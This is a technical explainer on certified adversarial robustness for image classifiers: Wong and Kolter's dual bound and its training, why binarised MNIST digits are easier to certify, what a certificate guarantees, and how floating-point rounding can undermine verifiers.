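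The two-pixel example has one rival. Its loss is 0.31 at the original image and 0.51 at the worst image in the ball, and its robust loss is 0.64. A robust loss below log 2, about 0.69, means that the image has a certificate, because the sum is less than 1 only if every $J_r$ is positive.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, which can become small while the network remains vulnerable. The robust loss is an upper bound, so a small value rules this out for the training images, but test images need their own certificates.

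Gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The robust loss and the ranges $l$ and $u$ are computed using matrix products, absolute values and fractions such as $u/(u-l)$, which are differentiable except at isolated points. Standard software can therefore differentiate the whole calculation, including how changing a first-layer weight would narrow the ranges in later layers. A solver that returned only "robust" or "not robust" would not provide a gradient for training.

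### Training in practice

Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 100 units and the ten scores. They trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) in batches of 50, at a radius of 0.1.

Some runs never converged, depending on the random starting weights. Wong and Kolter fixed this by raising ε in equal steps from 0.05 to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs. Every starting point that they had seen fail then converged. They do not explain the failures. A plausible reason is that an untrained network has very loose bounds at a large radius, and shrinking all the weights towards zero quickly reduces the robust loss. A network with all its weights at zero gives every class the same score whatever the input, so its robust loss is log 10, about 2.3, at any radius. Starting with a small radius can let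 the network learn to tell digits apart before the radius grows.

The 100 epochs took about five hours on a single graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Most of that computation goes into the term $\epsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1$, which the algorithm needs for every hidden unit as well as for the margins. The norm is a sum of absolute values, so the computer has to work out each entry of $\hat\nu_1$ separately, which takes one pass through the network for each of the 784 pixels. The triangle term likewise takes another pass for each unstable unit. Larger networks need more passes, and each pass takes more computation, so in the worst case time and memory grow with the square of the number of units.

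### Random projections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, replaced these passes with a fixed number of random ones. Their method relies on a property of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Multiply the entries of a vector $v$ by independent standard Cauchy numbers and add the results. The sum has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by $\lVert v\rVert_1$. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has a median of 1, so the median absolute value of many such sums is close to the norm:

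$$\lVert v\rVert_1 \approx \text{median}\big(|v^T r_1|, \dots, |v^T r_m|\big)$$

Here each $r$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a Cauchy distribution. For $v = (-0.5, 1.5)$, the absolute values of the sums have a median of 2, the same as the norm in the two-pixel example.

The dual network is linear, so passing a random vector $r$ through it gives $v^T r$ for all the units in a layer at once, without computing the entries of $v$ individually. With 50 random vectors, this takes 50 passes instead of 784, one for each pixel. The triangle term can be estimated similarly, because $[\nu]_+ = (|\nu| + \nu)/2$. Another set of random vectors gives an estimate of the absolute-value part, and one ordinary pass gives the rest.

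For a fixed number of random vectors, the amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the network. On a single convolutional layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 units, while the calculation with random vectors handled 4.2 million in under a second. Wong and colleagues' largest MNIST network had 82,536 units, about 17 times as many as the small one, and an epoch took 29 times as long (2,174 seconds compared with 74). With quadratic growth, it would have taken nearly 300 times as long.

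At ε = 0.1, training the small network with a bound estimated from 50 random vectors gave a provable robust error of 4.99%, only slightly worse than the 4.48% from training with the exact bound. Wong and colleagues report that even ten vectors gave comparable test error.

The median can be lower than the true norm, which makes $J$ too high. An image could then appear to have a certificate when the proof does not hold. In training, such errors vary from batch to batch and partly cancel out, but a certificate has to be right for its particular image. Wong and colleagues therefore compute the exact bound at test time, which takes less memory than exact training because there are no gradients to store.

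For networks where even that takes too much computation, Wong and colleagues propose a certificate that holds with high probability. It uses a different estimator and increases the result to be safe. On Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, 6,572 norm estimates have to be valid at once. For 99% confidence in all of them, the method would estimate each norm ten times, using 200 random vectors each time, then take the largest estimate and increase it by 28%. The larger norms lower $J$, so fewer images would pass.

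### Why training tightens the bound

On an untrained network the relaxation is loose at large radii, but the optimiser can change the weights to tighten it. The triangle term in $J$ penalises unstable units and shrinks to zero as either end of a unit's range approaches zero. Moving a unit's range until it no longer contains zero therefore lowers the robust loss, even if the network's answers stay the same.

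Wong and Kolter counted the units in their trained MNIST network that were always on, always off or unstable. In the first hidden layer, more than half the units were always off for an average image, and only a small share were unstable. In the second, more units were always on than always off, and a similarly small share were unstable. In the third, about 90% were always off and hardly any were unstable.

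Tjeng and colleagues later gave exact figures for the same network. Of its 4,804 units, an average of 121 could switch within a ball of radius 0.1. A network of the same design had 546 such units after adversarial training, which does not penalise instability directly. Tjeng and colleagues also used Wong and Kolter's method to train the same design at larger radii, and measured each network at its own radius:

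| Radius | Possibly unstable | Always on | Always off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 1,553 | 3,130 |
| 0.2 | 116 | 3,203 | 1,486 |
| 0.3 | 151 | 3,991 | 662 |
| 0.4 | 173 | 4,353 | 279 |

These ranges are tighter than the dual bound's, so the training algorithm itself would count more unstable units. The measured number barely rises when the training radius quadruples. But when the network trained at 0.1 was held fixed, the number jumped as soon as the test radius passed about 0.102, so the training had made units stable only as far as the loss required.

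*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) explicitly encourages stability by adding a penalty of $-\tanh(1 + ul)$ for each unit to adversarial training. The penalty is high when $l$ and $u$ have opposite signs and both are far from zero. An exact solver ran 4 to 13 times faster on the resulting networks, so stable units also help methods that do not use the relaxation. On the original greyscale digits at ε = 0.3, the solver certified 80.68% of test images.

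The dual bound has a second source of looseness, the use of a formula in place of the best multipliers. Wong and Kolter checked this by solving the linear program exactly and comparing its minimum with $J$. The two were extremely close on their robustly trained network, and much further apart on untrained and ordinarily trained ones. Salman and colleagues measured the effect on certificates, using MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives the exact robust error, followed by the provable robust error from each method:

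| Training | Radius | Exact | Linear program | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the dual bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Against the dual bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |

The entry for the adversarially trained network is a range because the exact solver ran out of time on some images. For the network trained against the dual bound at a radius of 0.3, the triangle relaxation accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the gap between the exact result and the dual bound, and the shortcut in the dual accounted for the other 6.7. The shortcut includes both the fixed slopes and the looser ranges for hidden units. The small networks at that radius had high error rates even on unperturbed digits, so the gap may be a different size for better networks.

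*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) tightens the bound during training without changing the relaxation, by adding penalties that push the network towards weights for which the relaxed and original problems agree. Switching to a tighter relaxation has less predictable results. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) proves that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network obtainable with the tighter one has at least as much certified robustness as the best obtainable with the other. But gradient descent does not always find that network, and in the paper's experiments a relaxation strictly tighter than plain intervals produced networks with worse certified robustness.

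## The result on binarised MNIST and why black-and-white pixels help

The images, as well as the training method, affect how tight the bound becomes after training. Ding and colleagues applied Wong and Kolter's training to the original grey handwritten digits and to the same digits rounded to black and white. It left 37.70% of the grey test images without a certificate, compared with 3.00% of the rounded ones.

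### The experiment

The network was a copy of Wong and Kolter's small MNIST network, with 4,804 ReLUs. Its two convolutional layers have 16 and 32 channels, and both move their filters two pixels at a time. A channel is a set of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image.

Ding and colleagues also kept the 100 epochs and the batches of 50. They trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a constant learning rate of 0.001, and raised ε linearly from 0.01 to 0.3 over the first 50 epochs.

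The trained network misclassified 235 of the unperturbed rounded test digits, a clean error of 2.35%. A misclassified image can't have a certificate, so these 235 are included in the 3.00% of images that lack one. Only 65 correctly classified images lack a certificate.

The paper gives the radius for training but does not separately state the radius for the final certificates. That radius was presumably also 0.3, since training ended at that value and the paper's PGD attacks on MNIST use it too. For the original digits, the paper reports the 37.70% error but no clean accuracy, and it reports an even higher error on CIFAR-10.

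### Why evenly spread images would be vulnerable

The experiment was meant to contrast with some pessimistic theory in the same paper. Suppose that every pixel is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above ½. A classifier that checks the first pixel makes no mistakes. A perturbation of radius ε can change its output only if that pixel is within ε of ½, which holds for a fraction 2ε of images, or 20% at ε = 0.1.

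Now let the label depend on whether the average of all the pixels is above ½. A perfect classifier is still easy to write down, but the average of hundreds of random pixels is nearly always very close to ½, so a slight shift in every pixel carries it across. With $d$ pixels, the robust error of the perfect classifier is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}$$

which is 96.8% for 784 pixels at ε = 0.1. An invertible map can turn one problem into the other, image by image, with the labels unchanged. Such a map never alters the lowest achievable clean error, but here it raises the robust error of the perfect classifier from 20% to almost 100%.

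The paper's main theorem covers every possible way of dividing up evenly spread images. Take any region $A$ that fills at least half of the unit cube, and let $P(A)$ be its volume. The points within Euclidean distance ε of $A$ then fill a volume of at least

$$\Phi\big(\epsilon\sqrt{2\pi} + \Phi^{-1}(P(A))\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With ten equally common classes, let $A$ be everything outside one class, so that its volume is 0.9. At ε = 0.5 the formula gives 0.994. The class has a volume of 0.1, and at most 0.006 of it is farther than 0.5 from another class. A classifier with no clean errors is therefore vulnerable at 94% or more of the images.

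The theorem's lower bound on robust error also holds for the ℓ∞ distance, which the certificates use, because two images within a Euclidean distance of 0.3 differ by at most 0.3 at every pixel. With ε = 0.3, the radius used for binarised MNIST, the formula implies that if digits filled the cube evenly, every perfectly accurate classifier would have a robust error of at least 79%.

Ding and colleagues calculate that for images spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the vulnerable share is at least 97% at a Euclidean radius of 0.09. They suggest that photographs are distributed more like the ball than the cube, which might partly explain why robustness is harder to achieve on them, but they don't measure this.

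Real digits are far from evenly spread over the cube, as the paper acknowledges. An image drawn uniformly at random from the cube looks like grey static, whereas every binarised digit sits on a corner. The 3.00% result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes evenly spread data. It does show that accurate classifiers of 784-pixel images need not be fragile. The remaining question is which property of the digits makes the difference.

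### From black and white to blurred

Ding and colleagues made a series of blurred digits to see how robustness changes between the extremes. They averaged each pixel with its neighbours over a small square, then kept the brighter of the original and averaged values. The strokes stay white and gain a grey halo that widens with the size of the square, but people can easily read the digits in every version.

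On each version they trained one network normally and another with adversarial training, and tested the adversarially trained network with PGD at ε = 0.3. This network was larger than the certified one, with 32 and 64 channels and a layer of 1,024 units.

| Version of MNIST | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
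| Binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Blurred, square of 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Blurred, square of 4 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| Blurred, square of 6 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 87.6% |
| Blurred, square of 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changes down the table, while the attack error grows from 1.9% to 16.9%. Most of those errors are on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

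Larger networks did not improve accuracy much on the blurred digits. With four times as many channels, accuracy under PGD was 94.9% on the original digits and 83.8% on the most blurred. With an eighth as many, it was still 94.5% on the binarised digits, close to the full-sized network's accuracy on the originals. Adding training images stopped helping at about 27,000, fewer than half of those available.

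The same pattern appears in other kinds of picture. When Ding and colleagues pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs most of the way towards 0 and 1, accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 78.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.3%. They also ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, to produce black-and-white outlines. Ordinary accuracy was lower on the outlines than on the grey pictures (88.3% compared with 92.7%), but accuracy under PGD was higher (86.6% compared with 65.3%). So how hard images are to classify is a poor guide to how hard they are to classify robustly.

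### Room to move and distance between classes

Black-and-white pixels may help because, when values must stay between 0 and 1, they can change in only one direction, which gives them half the range of mid-grey pixels. Across 784 pixels, this makes the volume of the permitted region around a binarised image smaller than that of a full ball by a factor of $2^{784}$.

Ding and colleagues tested this by letting PGD push pixels below 0 and above 1, which gives every image a ball of the same size:

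| Version of MNIST | PGD within 0 to 1 | PGD without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| Original | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Blurred, square of 3 | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| Blurred, square of 5 | 89.6% | 89.9% |

They reject the explanation on this evidence. That seems right for the original and blurred digits, because the extra room made no difference. The case for rejecting it is weaker for the binarised digits, because the attack cut their lead over the originals from three percentage points to one. Adversarial training probably never included values outside the normal range, which may explain some of that drop.

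The certificates give a cleaner comparison because Wong and Kolter's perturbation ball is not clipped to the pixel range of 0 to 1, so it is the same size around a binarised digit as around a grey one. The provable robust error was still 3.00% on binarised MNIST and 37.70% on the greyscale version.

Rounding pixels to black or white may also help by moving different digits farther apart, which gives a classifier more room to place its boundary. Ding and colleagues measured this separation using Euclidean distances between each image and its nearest neighbours in other classes. The ℓ∞ distance is uninformative here because two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other. Classifiers were generally more robust on versions of the data with larger Euclidean distances.

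They then broke the link by reducing the contrast of the original and binarised digits until the distances matched those of the blurred ones. The figures are accuracies under PGD at ε = 0.3:

| Distance between classes | Blurred | Original, lower contrast | Binarised, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

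At equal distances, the binarised digits were still far more robust than the blurred ones, so distance alone can't be the explanation.

The last column is further evidence against the first explanation. In the top row, the binarised digits have pixel values of about 0.09 and 0.91, so each pixel can vary over a range of 0.39 instead of 0.3. The permitted regions are larger by volume than those of the original digits, yet accuracy under attack is 3.5 points higher than the 95.1% on the originals. Ding and colleagues conclude that neither factor fully accounts for the results and leave the question open.

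### Rounding undoes the perturbation

Each pixel in the low-contrast binarised digits still has one of two values, as in the originals. Those values are more than 0.6 apart, so a change of 0.3 can't move a pixel halfway from one to the other. Anyone who knows the two values can therefore recover the unperturbed image.

For ordinary binarised digits, rounding the pixels undoes any perturbation of radius below 0.5, so a classifier that rounds its input has an exact robust error equal to its clean error.

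In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used this argument to explain why robustness had proved so much easier on MNIST than on photographs. They compared two artificial two-class problems. In the first, every pixel is a class average plus normally distributed noise. In the second, every pixel is −1 or +1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. They set the noise in both problems so that a single training example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% clean error.

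With normally distributed noise, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, and no training algorithm can do much better. With two-valued pixels, a linear classifier also needs many more examples to be robust. But if a threshold first resets each pixel to −1 or +1, the classifier learned from one example is robust at every radius below 1, which corresponds to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

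One test of the idea on the original MNIST digits replaced a network's first layer with two fixed units per pixel, ReLU($x - \epsilon$) and ReLU($x - (1 - \epsilon)$). The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, it came close to the best results of the time with no other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take the whole range of values, the same layer made no significant difference.

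Rounding also discards information. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows two images that a person reads as different digits but that become identical when rounded. A classifier that rounds must therefore give both the same label.

### A threshold layer that the relaxation handles exactly

The rounding argument explains why a robust classifier exists, but not why the convex relaxation can certify one. A ReLU network can't copy rounding exactly, because rounding jumps at 0.5 and a ReLU network is continuous. The derivation below shows that a network can still recover the original black-and-white pixels with no unstable units. It does not come from any of these papers, but checking it takes only arithmetic.

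At ε = 0.3 the network has to turn every value from −0.3 to 0.3 into 0 and every value from 0.7 to 1.3 into 1, and its behaviour in between doesn't matter. Two ReLUs in sequence can do this for a pixel with value $t$:

$$s(t) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{t - 0.3}{0.4}\right)\right)$$

This is a ramp. It is 0 up to $t = 0.3$, climbs in a straight line, and is 1 from $t = 0.7$ onwards. The ranges over the ball are:

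| Original pixel | Range of $t$ | Input to the inner ReLU | Input to the outer ReLU | Range of $s(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.3 to 0.3 | −1.5 to 0, always off | 1, always on | 0 |
| White | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 to 2.5, always on | −1.5 to 0, always off | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.25 to 1.25, unstable | −0.25 to 1, unstable | 0 to 1 |

For a black or white pixel, both units are stable and one of them is always off. The unit that is off has a slope of 0 in the backward pass that computes the dual bound, so the pixel's entry in $\hat\nu_1$ is 0. Since every pixel is black or white, the term $\epsilon\lVert\hat\nu_1\rVert_1$ is 0. The rest of the network receives the original image whatever the perturbation, so none of its units can switch, and the bound $J$ equals the margin at the original image. Every correctly classified digit therefore gets a certificate, and the provable robust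 error equals the clean error.

Placing this layer in front of the ordinarily trained network that classified 98.5% of the binarised digits correctly would give a provable robust error of 1.5%, half the 3.00%, without any robust training. The construction also works at any other radius ε below 0.5, with a ramp from ε to 1 − ε.

The network that Ding and colleagues certified has room for such a layer. The same ramp is the difference of two units side by side:

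$$s(t) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.7)}{0.4}$$

Apart from the scaling, these are the two units per pixel in the layer that Schmidt and colleagues built. Both units are off for a black pixel. For a white pixel both are on, and the perturbation cancels in the subtraction. The first convolutional layer moves two pixels at a time, so each position would have to handle a block of four pixels, which needs eight of the 16 channels. The second layer's filters could do the subtraction.

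Training evidently did not find this solution exactly, because the solution would have given every correctly classified image a certificate, and 65 of them lacked one. The paper doesn't describe the learned filters, so we don't know how close training came.

### What grey pixels change

At ε = 0.3, the threshold layer gives no protection for a mid-grey pixel. The pixel's range of 0.2 to 0.8 covers the whole ramp, so an attacker can set the output to anything from 0 to 1. Paler and darker greys give the attacker less control, but they all cause some looseness in the relaxation. Any pixel strictly between 0 and 0.6 makes the inner ReLU unstable, and any strictly between 0.4 and 1 does the same to the outer one.

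The volumes that Ding and colleagues calculated give a minimum for the number of grey pixels, meaning those that are neither fully black nor fully white. A grey pixel can vary over a range at most twice as wide as a black or white one can. On average, the permitted region around an original digit is about $2^{64}$ times as large as the region around its rounded version, so at least 64 of the 784 pixels in an average digit, or 8%, are grey. By the same reasoning, the digits blurred over squares of 3 and 5 pixels have at least 96 and 127 grey pixels. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports that 81.3% of MNIST pixels are background, so at most about 19% could be grey. Many of those are probably almost white.

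This small minority of pixels greatly affects robustness. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a network that rounds every image it receives, and attacked it on the original grey digits. Its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 64% at ε = 0.3. On black-and-white digits, the same attacks would not have lowered its accuracy. On the grey digits, an ordinary network without rounding fell to 0% under the same kinds of attack, and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released kept 88%. Rounding without adversarial training therefore achieved much of the robustness measured on MNIST at the time.

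Rounding protects the network only when the limit applies to each pixel separately. When Schott and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation to 1.5, the rounding network was only 3% accurate, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. A perturbation of that size can move nine black pixels to 0.5, where rounding turns them white.

Networks also learn thresholds on their own during adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that two networks they had adversarially trained on the original digits each used only three of the 32 filters in the first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it computed ReLU($\alpha x - \beta$) for one pixel, and its output doesn't change while that pixel stays below the threshold. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports similar thresholding in networks trained against several types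 of perturbation at once.

Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image. One likely reason is that a single unit of this kind blocks changes to dark pixels but passes on every change to a bright one, whereas rounding, or a pair of units like the pair above, blocks both. A larger radius also lets an attacker flip more pixels. At ε = 0.1, where Schmidt and colleagues succeeded, only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can cross the midpoint. At 0.3, every pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 can, and the later layers have to classify the image correctly whichever of these pixels the attacker flips.

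## What a provable robust error certifies and what it does not

For a test image $x$ with true label $y$, a certificate proves that

$$\text{for every } x' \in B_\epsilon(x), \text{ the highest score at } x' \text{ belongs to class } y$$

A certificate applies to one network, one image and one radius. It holds however an attacker finds $x'$, even if the attacker knows every weight, has unlimited computing time or uses a method not yet invented. Retraining or compressing the network changes the weights, so the new version needs new certificates.

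The proof covers only the predicted label. A perturbation can shrink the margin from very large to barely positive without violating the certificate, so a system that also uses the network's confidence has no guarantee about its value.

The 3.00% summarises 9,700 such statements, each covering its own ball. The permitted region around a binarised digit has a volume of $0.3^{784}$, so all 9,700 together make up only about one part in $10^{406}$ of the images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Nearly all the other images are grey static, which has no correct label.

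### The 300 images without a certificate

The clean accuracy of 97.65% and the provable robust error of 3.00% divide the 10,000 test images into three groups:

| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified, with a certificate | 9,700 |
| Correctly classified, without a certificate | 65 |
| Misclassified before any perturbation | 235 |

For each of the 65 correctly classified images, at least one of the nine lower bounds on the margins was not positive. A non-positive lower bound does not mean that an attack exists. A successful attack or an exact solver could settle individual cases.

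So 3.00% is not the share of digits that an attacker can get misclassified. That share is somewhere between 2.35% and 3.00%.

### Applying the figure to new images

The 9,700 certificates involve no statistics, but using 3.00% as an estimate for other digits does. If the test images are independent draws from some larger source, the 95% interval is

$$3.00\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{10{,}000}} = 3.00\% \pm 0.33 \text{ percentage points}$$

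or about 2.67% to 3.33%. For the 37.70% on the original grey digits, the same formula gives ±0.95 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the two versions of MNIST.

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because each writer contributed many digits, so the images are not fully independent. The interval also applies to a single trained network, and retraining from different starting weights would probably give a slightly different figure.

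New digits may also come from a different source, with other pens, scanners or handwriting. Ding and colleagues warn that such small shifts can affect robustness more than ordinary accuracy. They found that gamma correction, a standard brightness adjustment, affects how accurate adversarially trained networks are under attack on CIFAR-10. This suggests that a network's robustness may differ between photographs taken in different light.

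We can't check a certificate directly for a new image because we don't know its true label. Wong and Kolter instead compute the same bounds with the predicted class in place of the true label. If all nine bounds are positive, every image within ε of the new one gets the same prediction. Otherwise, the test flags the image as suspicious.

This test detects every attack within the radius. Suppose an attacker takes an image that the network classifies correctly and changes the prediction by moving the image at most ε. The original image is then within ε of the altered one and has a different prediction, so the bounds around the altered image can't all be positive. An image that passes the test may still be misclassified if the network was wrong about it before any attack.

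The test would also raise between 65 and 300 false alarms on the unperturbed binarised test digits. It would flag the 65 that are correctly classified but uncertified, and might flag some or all of the 235 that are misclassified.

An attacker can cause many more false alarms. They can take any certified digit, raise its black pixels to 0.3 and lower its white ones to 0.7. The certificate guarantees that the network still classifies this washed-out digit correctly. But a uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is only 0.2 away. The network gives that grey image a single label, so the test must flag the washed-out version of every certified digit from the other nine classes. The same attack works at any radius of 0.25 or more. An attacker can therefore make the system reject most of its input even if they can't fool the classifier.

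Wong and Kolter also compute, for each image, the largest radius at which the bounds around the predicted class stay positive. This takes five or six steps of Newton's method. For correctly classified images of the original digits, the radius was around 0.007 with an ordinarily trained network and around 0.1 with a network trained at ε = 0.1. Misclassified images tended to have smaller radii, so a small radius is a hint that the prediction may be wrong.

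### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 because the computer rounds the 1 away before the subtraction, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can invalidate a certificate both when the certifier computes its bounds and when the network classifies an image.

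*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) was the first to find misclassified images that a verifier had ruled out. It searched for inputs almost exactly ε from the point where the network's answer changes, where a tiny numerical error can change the verifier's result.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates on ordinary images and unmodified classifiers. For each image, they took the largest radius the certifier would accept, moved the image that far towards the nearest rival class, and tried many neighbouring floating-point values. The attack succeeded on up to 23% of images for a linear classifier on MNIST and up to 15% for a neural network. These figures use ordinary floating-point software to check that the change to the image is within the radius. When the true size of the change had to be within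 the radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

A fixed radius such as 0.3 is much harder to attack, since most certified images pass by a clear margin. Lowering every certified radius by a small constant is not a reliable fix, because the rounding errors that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from $10^{-13}$ to $10^3$, depending on the data and the model. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the dual bound, this would mean rounding $l$, $u$ and $J$ in the safe direction at each step.

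Safe rounding in the certifier does not help if the network itself computes something different from what the proof assumes. Murray measured how much this matters for a certifier that avoids rounding errors by using exact fractions. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) presented this certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny. The certifier bounds how fast each margin can change with Euclidean distance, and certifies an image if each margin is larger than its bound times the radius.

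Murray tested it on three image classifiers that ran in 32-bit arithmetic, including one for MNIST. All three had counterexamples, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual radius (a Euclidean distance of 0.3 for MNIST), a PGD search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample to any certified test image. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in normally trained networks of this size seem far too small to matter for most images.

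Rounding errors are more dangerous when an adversary supplies the weights. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the changes practically cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers make rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found a misclassified image within the radius.

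Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, took an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained at ε = 0.1 and added units that detect how the computer does its arithmetic. One such unit adds 512 ones and the number $2^{24}$, then subtracts $2^{24}$. If the ones are added first, the result is 512. If $2^{24}$ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The result can switch on a hidden part of the network that changes the network's predictions.

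One of their networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had the same two accuracies on a single graphics processor, depending on whether it received the digits in batches of ten or one at a time. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test digits. All of them flagged the batch-size network, but none flagged the network whose accuracy depended on precision or the one that used the sum of 512 ones. The network that used the sum never malfunctioned in the eight environments they tried.

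Ding and colleagues trained their own network, so a hidden trigger is not a realistic worry for the 3.00% figure. It would be a realistic worry for anyone who downloads a network that is claimed to be certified. Measuring clean accuracy on the machine that will run the network would expose a failure as large as 0.11%, but could miss the subtler damage in Murray's example.

A certifier can also contain programming errors. Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier certifier miscalculated its bounds for networks with very small weights. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's answers practically unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the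 images it had certified. A separate bug made it certify any output in which all the scores were equal.

Running PGD on certified images takes little compute, and a single successful attack proves that something is wrong. It would have exposed the 98.42% immediately. Rarer errors may need harder tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a set of problems that each have a planted counterexample that is hard to find with PGD. A verifier that reports a proof for any of them probably has a bug.

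Another safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof for a small, separate program to check. The multipliers behind the dual bound suit this well because checking them takes only arithmetic. Exact solvers produce much longer proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortened such proofs by 37% to 82% by removing facts that the final argument does not need. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks inside the proof assistant Lean and uses the same definition to run a network and to check bounds on it. The proof still does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors.

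Some verifiers check the network's floating-point behaviour directly, so their certificates account for rounding. One approach is to translate the network into an ordinary C program and run general-purpose software verifiers on it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 problems. The verifier ESBMC, in its basic configuration, solved 162 correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

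Murray's own method keeps the usual bound and also requires the margin to exceed the largest rounding error that could occur anywhere in the ball. The table gives the share of test images that are both correct and certified. It also includes DeepPoly, a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately, as Wong and Kolter do, and uses the ℓ∞ norm:

| Verifier and data | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
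|---|---|---|
| Murray, MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% |
| DeepPoly, MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Murray, CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% |
| DeepPoly, CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The 32-bit results for DeepPoly are slightly too favourable, because Murray's adaptation leaves out part of the rounding. On MNIST, both methods lose less than half a percentage point. These networks have a different design from the one that Ding and colleagues certified, and the ℓ∞ radius for DeepPoly was only about 0.011, so the losses can't simply be added to the 3.00%. They do suggest that rounding is a minor concern for small networks on MNIST, although the CIFAR-10 results show that it can matter more elsewhere.

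### Changes outside the ball

Two different black-and-white images differ by exactly 1 in at least one pixel, so their ℓ∞ distance is 1. A ball of any radius below 1, such as 0.3, around a binarised digit therefore contains no other black-and-white image.

If a scanner or program produces only pure black and white, none of the perturbed images that the certificate covers can reach the network. The certificate then adds nothing beyond the network's correct classification of the original digit. It matters only if someone can introduce greys between the rounding step and the network. Even then, a program that expects black and white input could detect any such change by checking for grey pixels.

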